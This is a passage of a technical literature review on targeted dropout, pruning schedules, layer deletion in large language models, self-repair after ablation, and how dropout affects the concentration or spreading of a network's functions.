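Targeted dropout helped less on ImageNet, where the task uses more of the network's capacity. Gomez and colleagues trained a residual network of about a hundred layers with γ = 0.50 and α = 0.50. Deleting half the weights lowered its accuracy from 75.7% to 68.8%, while the accuracy of a network trained without targeted dropout fell from 75.9% to 45.0%. The network trained with targeted dropout dropped to 50.5% with 60% of its weights deleted and to 14.8% with 70% deleted.

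Deleting units hurt accuracy more. With 20% of units deleted, the targeted network kept 59.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 1.8%. With 30% deleted, the targeted network fell to 33.0%, even though training had targeted half its units. So the share of a network that training protects on an easy task poorly predicts the share it protects on a hard one.

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports much better results on ImageNet than targeted dropout achieved, using gradual pruning during training. This method removed the smallest weights in stages and let a removed weight return if later updates made it large enough. A 50-layer residual network kept 76.52% accuracy with 80% of its weights removed, compared with 76.69% for the full network. Training took one and a half times the usual number of steps, and the first layer was not pruned. The networks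 differ, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for targeted dropout, but the gap is wide. Targeted dropout does well compared with pruning all at once after ordinary training, but that is a weak baseline at high pruning rates. It still has the advantage of keeping the full network, from which a developer can cut networks of several sizes.

The batch normalisation problem doesn't affect the Transformer results, because that architecture stores no such averages. On English–German translation, an ordinary model scored 26.01 BLEU in full and 8.89 with 70% of its weights deleted. A model trained with targeted dropout (γ = 0.75, α = 0.66) scored 26.52 in full and 24.07 after the same deletion. With 80% deleted, the targeted model scored 12.39 and the ordinary one 0.24, but a translation model that scores 12.39 is of little use.

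Raising γ to 0.90 didn't make it safe to delete 90% of the weights. The resulting model scored 25.32 with all its weights, 22.41 with 70% of them deleted, and 0.64 with 90% deleted.

### Raising the rates during training

For very high pruning rates, Gomez and colleagues raised both γ and α gradually from zero during training, which they called ramping targeted dropout. They raised γ to 95% of its final value over the first 49 passes through the data and to the full value over the next 49. As a result, nearly all the weights can learn early in training, and the candidates are almost always dropped by the end.

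ResNet-32 still classified CIFAR-10 well with 99% of its weights deleted. The paper reports accuracies for this case from 87.03% in the text to 89.10% in one table. Its introduction gives the loss as less than 4%, but even the highest of these accuracies is 4.6 points below the 93.71% of the network trained without dropout. Here too, accuracy fell sharply past a certain point, from 79.88% with 99.2% of the weights deleted to 16.55% with 99.4% deleted.

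In effect, this variant has nearly finished pruning before training ends, because the network has already run for some time without the weights that are candidates for removal. It is more like the gradual pruning of Gale and colleagues than ordinary dropout.

### What the method costs

Targeted dropout usually lowers the accuracy of the full network. On ResNet-32, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.8 points when dropout targeted weights and by 1.5 to 4.3 points when it targeted units. The ramped version that targeted 90% of units lost no accuracy when those units were deleted, but its full network reached only 85.98% accuracy, almost eight points below the ordinary network.

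The exceptions are the ten-neuron network, which improved; a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, which stayed level; and the Transformer with γ = 0.75, which gained half a BLEU point. But the same Transformer predicted 58.31% of individual words or word pieces correctly, compared with 62.29% for the ordinary model, so whether it improved depends on the measure.

The other drawback is that targeted dropout relies on magnitude to measure importance. In *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), magnitude often does worse than scores that account for the loss. *Thanos* (2025) reports that magnitude pruning badly degrades large language models at high pruning rates, and that methods using a small sample of text consistently do better. Those networks had not been trained for magnitude pruning. Targeted dropout tries to train the network so that magnitude becomes a good measure of importance, which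 worked well on CIFAR-10 but only partly on ImageNet.

Steps 2 to 4 work with any score, so the ranking rule could in principle be replaced. Magnitude has a particular weakness when the goal is to remove a chosen capability. A weight's size is the same whatever text the network is processing, so it doesn't indicate which subject the weight is used for.

### Methods that learn what to drop

Several earlier methods let training itself determine which parts to remove. Louizos, Welling and Kingma designed one of the best known. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017), they multiply each weight by a random gate and train on

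average loss + λ × (expected number of non-zero gates).

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for keeping a weight. The L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero weight, whereas the older L1 penalty grows with a weight's size and so shrinks useful weights too. A simple on-off gate has no smooth slope for gradient descent to follow. Louizos and colleagues therefore draw each gate's value from a continuous range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and clip it to between 0 and 1, so that a gate can be exactly zero while its probability of being zero changes smoothly.

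Variational dropout multiplies each weight by random noise and learns a separate noise level for each one. The developer deletes weights with very high noise levels because they contribute little reliable information. The 2017 paper *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* reports reducing the number of weights by a factor of up to 280 in a small image network and up to 68 in a larger one, with negligible loss of accuracy.

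In *Smallify* (Leclerc, Vartak and colleagues, 2018), each neuron's output is multiplied by a learned switch, and a penalty pushes the switches towards zero. The switch of an unimportant neuron hovers around zero and keeps changing sign. When the sign has varied enough, the program removes the neuron and continues training. On CIFAR-10, Smallify matched the best accuracy of conventionally sized networks, 92.07%, with a network 2.2 times smaller.

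Gomez and colleagues compared all three with targeted dropout on ResNet-32. With 80% of the weights deleted, accuracy was 23.71% for L0 regularisation, 83.44% for variational dropout, and between 84.03% and 92.54% for the targeted settings in the table above. They suggest that L0 regularisation did badly partly because it makes a weight's magnitude a worse indicator of its importance.

Smallify did better than constant-rate targeted dropout at very high pruning rates. Its best run removed 98.8% of the weights by itself and kept 88.13% accuracy. It degraded quickly when Gomez and colleagues forced equal pruning rates on every weight matrix, but this takes away one of its strengths, which is learning a different rate for each layer. (Their comparison for deleting units is unusable. The ten Smallify accuracies listed for 0% to 90% of units deleted are identical to those listed elsewhere for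 90% to 99% of weights deleted, so one column is probably a copying error.)

Gale and colleagues tested L0 regularisation and variational dropout independently in thousands of experiments, and how the methods ranked depended on the network. On ImageNet, their L0 models kept full accuracy only when no weights were removed, and otherwise fell to chance. On translation, L0 regularisation and variational dropout gave the best models at low and middle pruning rates, but gradual magnitude pruning was best at high ones. Variational dropout kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet with fewer than 4% of the weights, far better than targeted dropout did there, but it more than doubled the memory needed for training.

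The practical advantage of targeted dropout over L0 regularisation and variational dropout is that the developer sets γ directly. With the other two methods, the pruning rate emerges from training, and the developer has to search for settings that give the desired rate.

### Pruning at random before training

A much simpler alternative is to delete a random part of the network before training and train the rest normally. Gomez and colleagues compared this with the ramped version of targeted dropout. When they deleted individual weights from ResNet-32, targeted dropout was more accurate at every deletion rate, with 92.51% accuracy versus 90.66% at 90% deleted and 88.80% versus 80.86% at 99%.

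The difference was much smaller for whole units. With 85% of them deleted, targeted dropout reached 88.59% accuracy and random pruning 88.52%, effectively a tie. A harder test used photographs from 100 classes and five training runs for each version of VGG-16, an older image network. Targeted dropout led by about four points at pruning rates from 75% to 90%. At 95%, random pruning led by 31.44% to 30.15%, but this gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

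One of the random networks, a ResNet-32 that started with only a quarter of its units, reached 90.50% accuracy. In the earlier unit results, the best constant-rate targeted network had 90.03% after losing 70% of its units and 89.78% with all of them. So the developer would have done slightly better by training the small network from the start.

### Later methods that train for a planned pruning rule

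The closest successor is CrAM, which Peste and colleagues designed to prepare a network for a pruning rule such as "keep the K largest weights". Each step first moves the weights slightly uphill, in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the rule C to get a temporary pruned network:

θ̃ = C(θ + ρ∇L(θ)).

The program computes the gradient of this pruned network, adds the gradient of the full one, and updates the full set of weights:

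θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ̃) + ∇L(θ)).

Here ρ and η are small step sizes. Unlike targeted dropout, CrAM trains the network in the form it will have after pruning, or very close to it. The full network's gradient protects the full network's accuracy and keeps small weights learning, which was the purpose of the randomness in targeted dropout. The preferred version picks a pruning rate at random on each step, so one trained network can be pruned to several sizes.

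Networks trained with CrAM lost almost no accuracy when Peste and colleagues pruned 70% to 80% of the weights at once, and about one percentage point at 90%. These results cover ImageNet and BERT, a language model that answers questions about a passage. The main drawback is that CrAM needs twice as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training, although fine-tuning with it briefly also helped considerably.

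SAFE (2025) uses the link between flatness and pruning in the Hessian estimate. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low under any small change, while gradually pulling them towards the nearest network with the desired number of zeros. An extended version replaces magnitude with other importance scores, including one useful for language models that multiplies a weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it. Lee and colleagues report results competitive with established methods on both images and language models, but in the language-model experiments they applied SAFE to models that were already trained.

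*EfficientLLM* (2025) prunes language models during pretraining, removing parts until the model reaches its target size. This took between 2.5 and 72.1 billion tokens in its experiments, and more training of this kind kept improving the pruned models. But the method produces a small model directly, and doesn't aim to leave a full model with parts a developer can remove later.

Large language models are still rarely trained for a planned pruning rule. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the field has largely settled on pruning finished models in a single step, because the older procedures required too much compute as models grew. Single-step pruning can remove a moderate share of the weights with very little loss in performance, but performance still collapses at extreme pruning rates.

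## Can large language models lose layers without being trained for it?

Ordinary language models can lose many layers and still do well on some tests without being trained for it. LayerDrop and similar methods are worth using only if they improve on this baseline. Fan and colleagues found in 2019 that transformers trained without LayerDrop performed badly after pruning, but later experiments on much larger models were more encouraging.

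### Deleting a quarter to a half of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open-weight models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. They looked for the block of consecutive layers that changes the direction of the signal least. If x is the signal entering a block and y the signal leaving it, the distance is

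d = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (|x| |y|) ),

which is 0 when x and y point the same way and ½ when they are at right angles. For each number n of layers to delete, they computed d for every block of n layers on sample texts, deleted the block with the smallest value, and connected the layers on either side.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, stayed nearly flat as the deleted block of layers grew, then fell suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came when 45% to 55% of the layers had been deleted for the Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. These models all date from 2023, so the exact thresholds are dated, but they vary too much between model families for any single figure to be representative.

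In *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the deleted layers need not be adjacent. Men and colleagues scored each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two signals in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions.) They then deleted the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining the model. The table shows the results for two Llama 2 models, which lost 9 of 32 and 10 of 40 layers.

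| Test | 7B, complete | 7B, pruned | 13B, complete | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 71.62 | 74.71 | 82.39 | 62.48 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74.78 | 66.64 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |

(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 for the pruned 13B model on MMLU, so its figures are inconsistent.) The larger model kept most of its ability to summarise, which the smaller one lost almost completely. But the larger model lost 20 points on BoolQ, where the smaller one gained slightly, so larger models don't always lose less when pruned.

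Deleting some layers does much more harm than deleting others. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the step that turns words into numbers, so without it the rest of the network receives unfamiliar inputs.

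The last layer also matters, mainly because of its feed-forward network. Men and colleagues found that deleting the whole last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention heads raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward network raised it to 12.35. They think this network is part of the mechanism that chooses the next word.

A model may not have a fixed set of spare layers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that, in Llama and Qwen models, which layers appear redundant can change substantially with the objective used to rank them. A layer that is redundant for one purpose may therefore be useful for another.

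### Why deep layers change the signal so little

Because of the residual connections, the final signal is the original input plus a sum of all the layers' contributions:

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

Each layer's input includes the contributions of all the earlier layers, so deleting layer 10 changes the input of layer 11, which changes the input of layer 12, and so on. Without this dependence, removing one of eighty layers would hardly matter. Because of it, Gromov and colleagues expected deletions to do little harm only where the signal changes slowly from layer to layer, and to do less harm near the output, where fewer layers remain to spread the error.

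Men and colleagues attribute the slow change of the signal in deeper layers to pre-normalisation, which most current language models use. Pre-normalisation rescales the signal to a standard size before each sub-layer processes it, so the sub-layer's output stays roughly the same size however large the signal on the residual connection has become. That signal keeps growing as the layers add to it, so each addition changes it proportionally less.

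Suppose each layer adds a contribution of length 1, at right angles to the signal so far. After L layers, the signal has length √L. A new contribution is half as long as the signal after 4 layers and an eighth as long after 64, so it changes the signal's direction much less. The mathematical argument in *ShortGPT* covers only networks with random starting weights, but Men and colleagues also observed high similarity between a deep layer's input and output in trained models.

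Deep layers can also contribute little to learning during training, according to an account called the "Curse of Depth" that *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises. In this account, the variance of the signal can grow exponentially with depth under pre-normalisation. The derivative of a deep layer then approaches the identity matrix, which means that the layer passes on small changes in its input almost unchanged.

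Two studies suggest that this under-use of depth is widespread. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer affects the calculations of all later ones, and found that layers in the second half depend very little on each other when the model predicts the current word. It also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of a separately trained deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kind of calculation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models across different sizes, kinds of training and levels of task difficulty, although it describes some of its measures as unstable.

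### What multiple-choice scores hide

Nearly every layer still contributes to predicting text. Men and colleagues also pruned a version of Llama 2 7B whose weights they stored at lower precision. Removing 9 of its 32 layers left its MMLU score almost unchanged, at 43.35 compared with 43.17, but made its next-word prediction much worse, raising perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, an increase in loss of about 1.6.

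A multiple-choice test checks only whether the model ranks the right option above a few others. Suppose a pruned model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of the three wrong options 1%. It would get the question right, but if it had to write the answer itself, it might instead produce an unrelated word that it gives a probability of 10%.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested this on questions that a model could answer both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. After pruning, the models often failed to write answers that they could still choose. This matters for testing whether dangerous knowledge is gone, because a model that no longer writes an answer may still contain enough information to choose it from a list.

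The loss is greatest on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, its scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, began to fall with the first deletions. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, so the test format can't fully explain the early drop. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers store much of a model's knowledge and that the deeper ones perform more complex calculations.

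Men and colleagues instead suspect that errors accumulate in long answers. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each word right, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right is 37%. Gromov and colleagues tested a similar idea by having their pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score again stayed flat over a range of deletions, so long answers alone don't seem to cause the damage. But the complete model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so a loss would be harder to detect.

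*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. The layers that caused these sharp drops varied by model and task. Summarisation on XSum stayed largely stable in these experiments, which is compatible with its collapse in Llama 2 7B after nine deletions because removing one layer is a much smaller change.

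### How much repair fine-tuning restores

After deleting layers, Gromov and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each model, a step they call "healing". They froze the model's original weights and trained small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. Llama 2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing used less than 0.02% as much text.

The repair brought next-word prediction close to its original level. Before the repair, the loss jumped to that of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU scores collapsed. After it, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted, and for Llama 2 70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. MMLU scores improved only modestly and still collapsed at nearly the same point. A repaired model can therefore predict ordinary text fairly well while scoring no better than chance on MMLU.

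Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which deletes the layers just before the last one without measuring any distances. Without repair this did badly, even after few deletions. With repair it almost matched the careful choice of layers. They conclude that the fine-tuning mainly repairs the mismatch where two formerly separate layers now meet, and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. (Whether fine-tuning can also bring back a capability that someone deleted on purpose is a separate matter.)

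Repairing a pruned model restored less of its writing ability than of its overall performance. Men and colleagues replaced the layers they had removed from Llama 2 7B with small feed-forward networks and retrained the model. Its average score over 13 tests rose from 41.22 to 43.16, compared with 47.78 for the complete model. Its score on XSum, a summarization test, rose from 0.67 to 4.89, about a quarter of the complete model's 19.40.

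### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

A network can also compensate for a deletion with no change to its weights, an effect called self-repair. When researchers remove a component, later components receive a different signal and produce different outputs, which sometimes make up for part of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied layer removal in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they looked at the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the raw score the model gives that word before turning its scores into probabilities.

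They measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. Its direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit, with all later layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output and let later layers respond. They took the replacement from the same layer's output on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts. This technique, resample ablation, removes the layer's information about the original prompt while keeping its output closer to normal than setting it to zero would.

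For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal could also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

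The first report of such backup behaviour, in GPT-2 Small, tentatively attributed it to dropout. That was reasonable, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with dropout, which favours networks with spare components. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* showed the same behaviour after training without dropout of either single units or whole layers. Dropout is therefore not needed for self-repair, though it might still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that training sometimes breaks components by accident, a kind of "natural dropout" that would favour networks with backups.

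#### How self-repair works

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct word's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so the prediction improved.

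Part of the effect is a by-product of normalisation. Before the model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final signal by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the signal, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S′ and everything that remains becomes larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

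If the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has taken over the head's function. This kind of repair recovers none of the lost information. It multiplies every word's logit by the same factor, so it can't put the right word back in first place.

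Rushing and Nanda give about 30% as a rough indication of LayerNorm's contribution, but they describe it once as a share of the self-repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the words where it mattered most, LayerNorm's divisor shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case when they set the head's output to zero, as pruning does.

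A second mechanism resembles the one *The Hydra Effect* describes in late feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons on any given prompt, and the neurons involved varied between prompts.

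They also discuss a more speculative explanation, that many layers independently refine the current guess at the next word. If an early head failed to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing would still be there, and a later head capable of the same task would respond to it. However, they noticed that heads with certain basic jobs, such as passing along information about the previous word, didn't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation.

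#### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests that much of the apparent repair comes from heads that already opposed each other. It argues that some heads work against others in the intact model, and that deleting one side releases the other. On the task where researchers first saw backup heads, all seven heads that responded to ablation as the paper predicted were already working against other heads in this way.

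Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers opposed each other in five of the seven model families they studied. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar in its place, especially early in the network.

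Real backup heads seem to exist alongside the counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, from a Pythia model with 410 million weights. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had been suppressing copied words gradually stopped doing so. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left to release, so releasing it could provide little further compensation.

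Backups also make importance rankings misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the damage from removing each one alone. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed. A developer could therefore delete a main component's backups because they seem unimportant, or delete only the main component and may leave the capability in place.

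### How much does dropout add?

Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 tolerates layer deletions better than Pythia, and suspect that dropout in GPT-2's training increased its redundancy. They also point out that GPT-2 has fewer weights per layer, so each deletion removes less. Comparing GPT-2 Medium with the smallest of their Pythia models reduces this difference in layer size, because each has 24 layers and a similar number of weights. But the two families still differ in their training text and in whether attention and feed-forward networks run in parallel.

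Dropout may also change how layers interact. Patrawala and colleagues found systematic opposition between neighbouring layers in every model family they tested except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they suggest that the use of dropout in these two designs may be the reason. This is plausible, since random dropout would often remove part of one layer's contribution but not the part of the next layer's that cancels it. They didn't test this by training a model with and without dropout.

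Training for removal helps most clearly with deletions that ordinary models handle badly. Gromov and colleagues kept the last layer and deleted those before it, but after LayerSkip training, Llama 2 7B could predict text fairly well without its second half, including the last layer. That training combined layer dropout with an early-exit loss and much more text, so the result can't be credited to dropout alone. LayerDrop also reduced the need for fine-tuning after deletion. Fan and colleagues' 16-layer model gained almost nothing from fine-tuning after losing half its layers, whereas Gromov and colleagues' models needed it to predict text well after large deletions.

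Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues made the fairest comparison by training otherwise similar language models with and without layer dropout, but they compared training loss only in models with fewer than a billion weights. Gromov and colleagues, whose largest model had 70 billion weights, suggested layer dropout during pretraining for future work. For models of that size, the existing results can't separate the effect of dropout from the tolerance for losing layers that ordinary training already produces.

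## Does dropout training concentrate a network's function or scatter it?

A network can keep working after a part is deleted, either because the part contributed almost nothing or because other parts can do the same work. Dropout can produce either situation, depending on which parts it switches off. Training tends to spread a function over many parts when all of them are equally likely to be dropped, but when some parts are protected from dropout, it tends to move the function into them.

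### A model with two units

The smallest useful example has two units whose outputs, w₁ and w₂, add up to the network's output. The correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Without dropout, every split that adds up to 1 has zero loss, so the loss does not favor 0.5 and 0.5 over 1 and 0.

Now suppose that each training step keeps each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of any unit it keeps, so that the average output stays at w₁ + w₂. The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the output. Each unit contributes either 0 or twice its weight, with equal probability, which gives a variance of w₁² for unit 1 and w₂² for unit 2. Therefore

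expected loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

The loss reaches its minimum of 1/3 at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. If only unit 1 contributes to the output, the minimum is 1/2, at w₁ = 1/2. The table shows where the difference comes from across the four cases, each with probability 1/4.

| Units present | Output, shared work | Squared error | Output, unit 1 alone | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4/3 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
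| unit 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| average | | 1/3 | | 1/2 |

Spreading the function across units makes the output slightly wrong in three cases but completely wrong in only one. With n units, the best weight for each unit and the resulting loss are both 1/(n + 1). Each added unit therefore lowers the loss, but by less than the one before.

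The result is very different if the program drops only unit 2. On the steps without unit 2, unit 1 has to produce the right answer alone, so w₁ must be 1. On the other steps the total must also be 1, so w₂ must be 0. For any drop rate for unit 2 between 0 and 1, this is the only solution with zero loss. All of the function is in the protected unit, so deleting the other one does not increase the loss.

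Many methods fall between these extremes. If the two units have drop rates α₁ and α₂, and the program divides the output of each unit it keeps by that unit's chance of being present, the best weights are in the proportion

w₁ : w₂ = (1 − α₁)/α₁ : (1 − α₂)/α₂.

With drop rates of 0.1 and 0.5, this ratio is 9 to 1. Ordinary dropout and LayerDrop use a single drop rate, which corresponds to equal risk, while nested dropout and LayerSkip drop some parts more often than others, which corresponds to unequal risk.

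Targeted dropout goes further because it fully protects whichever weights currently rank highest. If the two units start at 0.6 and 0.4, the program drops only unit 2, and the function moves into unit 1. If they start at 0.4 and 0.6, the function moves into unit 2 instead. The developer can find out afterwards where the function went but doesn't choose where it goes. The model fits Gomez and colleagues' Hessian result, in which low-ranked weights mattered much less after targeted dropout.

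The two units in the model are interchangeable and have only one job, but a unit in a real network may take part in many calculations and depend on other units for its input.

### Deleting units at random after dropout

The most direct test is to train a network with dropout and then delete a growing share of its units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with small networks that classify handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks trained on the correct labels and others on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The researchers then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images.

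Networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random labels both lost very little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. For the networks trained on correct labels, the dropout rate made little difference to how many deletions they could withstand.

Morcos and colleagues had predicted the failure of the memorising networks. A network can protect information from dropout by copying it to several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate makes necessary. Suppose three units hold the same information and dropout switches off each with probability 0.1. All three are switched off on one step in a thousand, so a fourth copy would bring almost no benefit. But deleting half of the network's units at random has a 12.5% chance of erasing all three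 copies, and deleting 80% has a 51% chance.

The networks trained on correct labels must owe some of their tolerance to something else. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network that has found a general pattern needs less of its capacity than one that has memorised every example, so a random deletion is less likely to remove something important. Training methods other than dropout also affect tolerance. In networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made accuracy consistently more robust to deletion.

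Whether dropout protects a network against losing units, up to the dropout rate, depends on the network and on which units are removed. Gomez and colleagues deleted the smallest units, not a random selection, and found that ordinary dropout made ResNet-32 less able to withstand their loss.

Average accuracy can also hide a concentrated function. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that individual units in image networks have little effect on overall accuracy but matter for the accuracy of particular classes. If a network has 100 equally common classes and a deletion makes it fail on one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. So even when the curve is flat in an experiment like that of Morcos and colleagues, some narrow abilities may still depend on a few units.

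### Why dropout can also raise modularity

Several experiments found that dropout makes networks more modular, meaning easier to divide into distinct groups of neurons. Dropout could still scatter functions in these networks, because the experiments did not measure modularity by the damage from deleting a unit.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked only at the weights. They treated each neuron as a point, joined neurons in adjacent layers by lines as strong as the absolute value of the weight between them, and used an algorithm to divide the points into clusters. Their score, called n-cut, is

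n-cut = Σ (connection weight leaving cluster i) / (total connection weight of the neurons in cluster i).

A low n-cut means that neurons connect mostly within their own cluster. Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, either without dropout or at a dropout rate of 0.5, and then pruned 90% of the weights. The table gives the n-cut for 12 clusters, averaged over five networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

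| Data | Stage | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | before pruning | 10.02 | 9.97 |
| MNIST | after pruning | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | before pruning | 9.88 | 9.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | after pruning | 8.69 | 8.11 |

Dropout lowered the n-cut in every row, but the effect was clear only after pruning. To check whether this was only because dropout changes the mix of large and small weights, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the networks again. On MNIST, the pruned networks' n-cut was 0.30 below that of their shuffled versions without dropout and 0.90 below with dropout, so dropout had also made the arrangement of the weights more clustered.

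The clusters were still far from separate. In the pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout, an average of 74% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 70% in those trained with dropout (calculated as the n-cut divided by the number of clusters). *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, calls its trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

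The effect was also less regular in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In one trained on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the n-cut from 8.19 to 8.84 before pruning but lowered it from 8.13 to 6.34 after pruning. In a smaller one trained on MNIST, dropout made no difference to the n-cut before pruning.

#### Clusters of near-copies

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation based on what the units do. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. In one group they varied the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.70, and in the others they varied penalties on large weights. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%.

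For each pair of units in a layer, they calculated how similar the units were, for example by how closely their activity rose and fell together across test images. They then looked for the division into clusters with the highest modularity score,

Q = (share of all similarity that lies within clusters) − (share expected by chance).

Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many units, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that units within a cluster had become more alike. The units had become near-copies, probably because this let one supply similar information when another was absent.

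A layer of four units in two pairs shows how copying raises the score. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between units of different pairs. There are two similarities of 0.6 and four of 0.2, so the share of total similarity within clusters is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q is 0.1. If the units in each pair become exact copies, with a similarity of 1, each function has a complete backup. The two clusters are the same as before, but the share rises to 2.0/2.8 = 0.71 and Q to 0.21.

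Modularity and scattering can therefore increase together. Removing a single unit does less damage, because its copy remains. Deleting the whole cluster would remove both copies and might do a great deal of damage. If an experiment deletes random units, it will mostly remove one copy at a time, so the network will appear robust even as Q rises because the layer has become easier to divide into groups.

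The groups may not be useful targets for removal, though. Lange and colleagues also grouped units by how they affect the output, and these groups matched poorly with those based on how units respond to the input. Units that respond to the same image features may therefore contribute to different decisions. Dropout's effect was most apparent in the scores based on the input.

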